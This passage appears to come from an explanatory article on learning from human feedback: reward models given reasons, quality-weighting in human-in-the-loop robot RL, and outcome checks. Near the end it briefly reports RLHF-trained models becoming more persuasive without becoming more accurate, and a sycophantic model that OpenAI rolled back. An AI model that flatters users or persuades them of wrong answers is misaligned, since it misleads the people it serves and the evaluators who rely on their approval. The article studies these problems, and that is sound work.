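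The researchers tested this in simulation with cubes whose colours they swapped after training. When the task was to pick up the larger cube, a reward model trained on two tasks without reasons predicted 60% of choices correctly, and one trained with reasons predicted 82%. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the accuracy of the model with reasons to 91% but hardly helped the one without, because every new comparison contained the same coincidence of size and colour. A model given reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons still predicted 78% of choices correctly.

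Reasons didn't always improve accuracy. With four tasks, the reward model was 86% accurate on cube pulling with reasons, compared with 91% without them. A program supplied all the choices and reasons, whereas real people may misstate why they prefer something. People can also state their reasons accurately and still judge badly. If someone prefers an answer because it agrees with them, saying so would help the reward model learn to reward flattery.

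### Weighting by quality

Training can give less weight to unreliable data, or lower the value of bad actions within it. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach, to stop HIL-SERL's critic from crediting the robot's mistakes when a person rescues an attempt. A program estimates the robot's progress from camera images and joint positions, and finds the stretch before the person took over when the robot was losing progress.

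The program then compares the critic's scores for the two actions at the moment of takeover. If the critic scores the robot's action 0.7 and the person's 0.5, it has wrongly rated the robot's action higher by 0.2. The program subtracts up to 0.2 from the training targets for the robot's earlier actions, with the largest reductions near the end of the bad stretch. Average success on five real tasks was 82.5%, compared with 58% for ordinary HIL-SERL, and the share of steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%. Some of the gain may come from the method also training the policy directly towards the person's actions.

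Filtering was less useful for RLHF. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the raters who agreed least with others didn't improve their reward model. Raters' uncertain judgements helped less than their confident ones but were still worth including. These results fit the finding from simulated feedback that moderate errors do not always harm the final policy.

### Checks against outcomes

If everyone giving guidance makes the same mistake, only a measure other than their approval can reveal it. Wen and colleagues knew the correct answers, so they could tell that their models had become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. In OHP-RL's bell task, the robot succeeded every time when it learned from both takeovers and task success, but only 34% of the time when it learned from human preferences alone.

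Few such checks exist for a conversation about someone's personal life. After the rollback, OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release process and said it would hold back a model over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may help identify advice that people come to regret, but someone who never learns that the advice was bad may stay satisfied.
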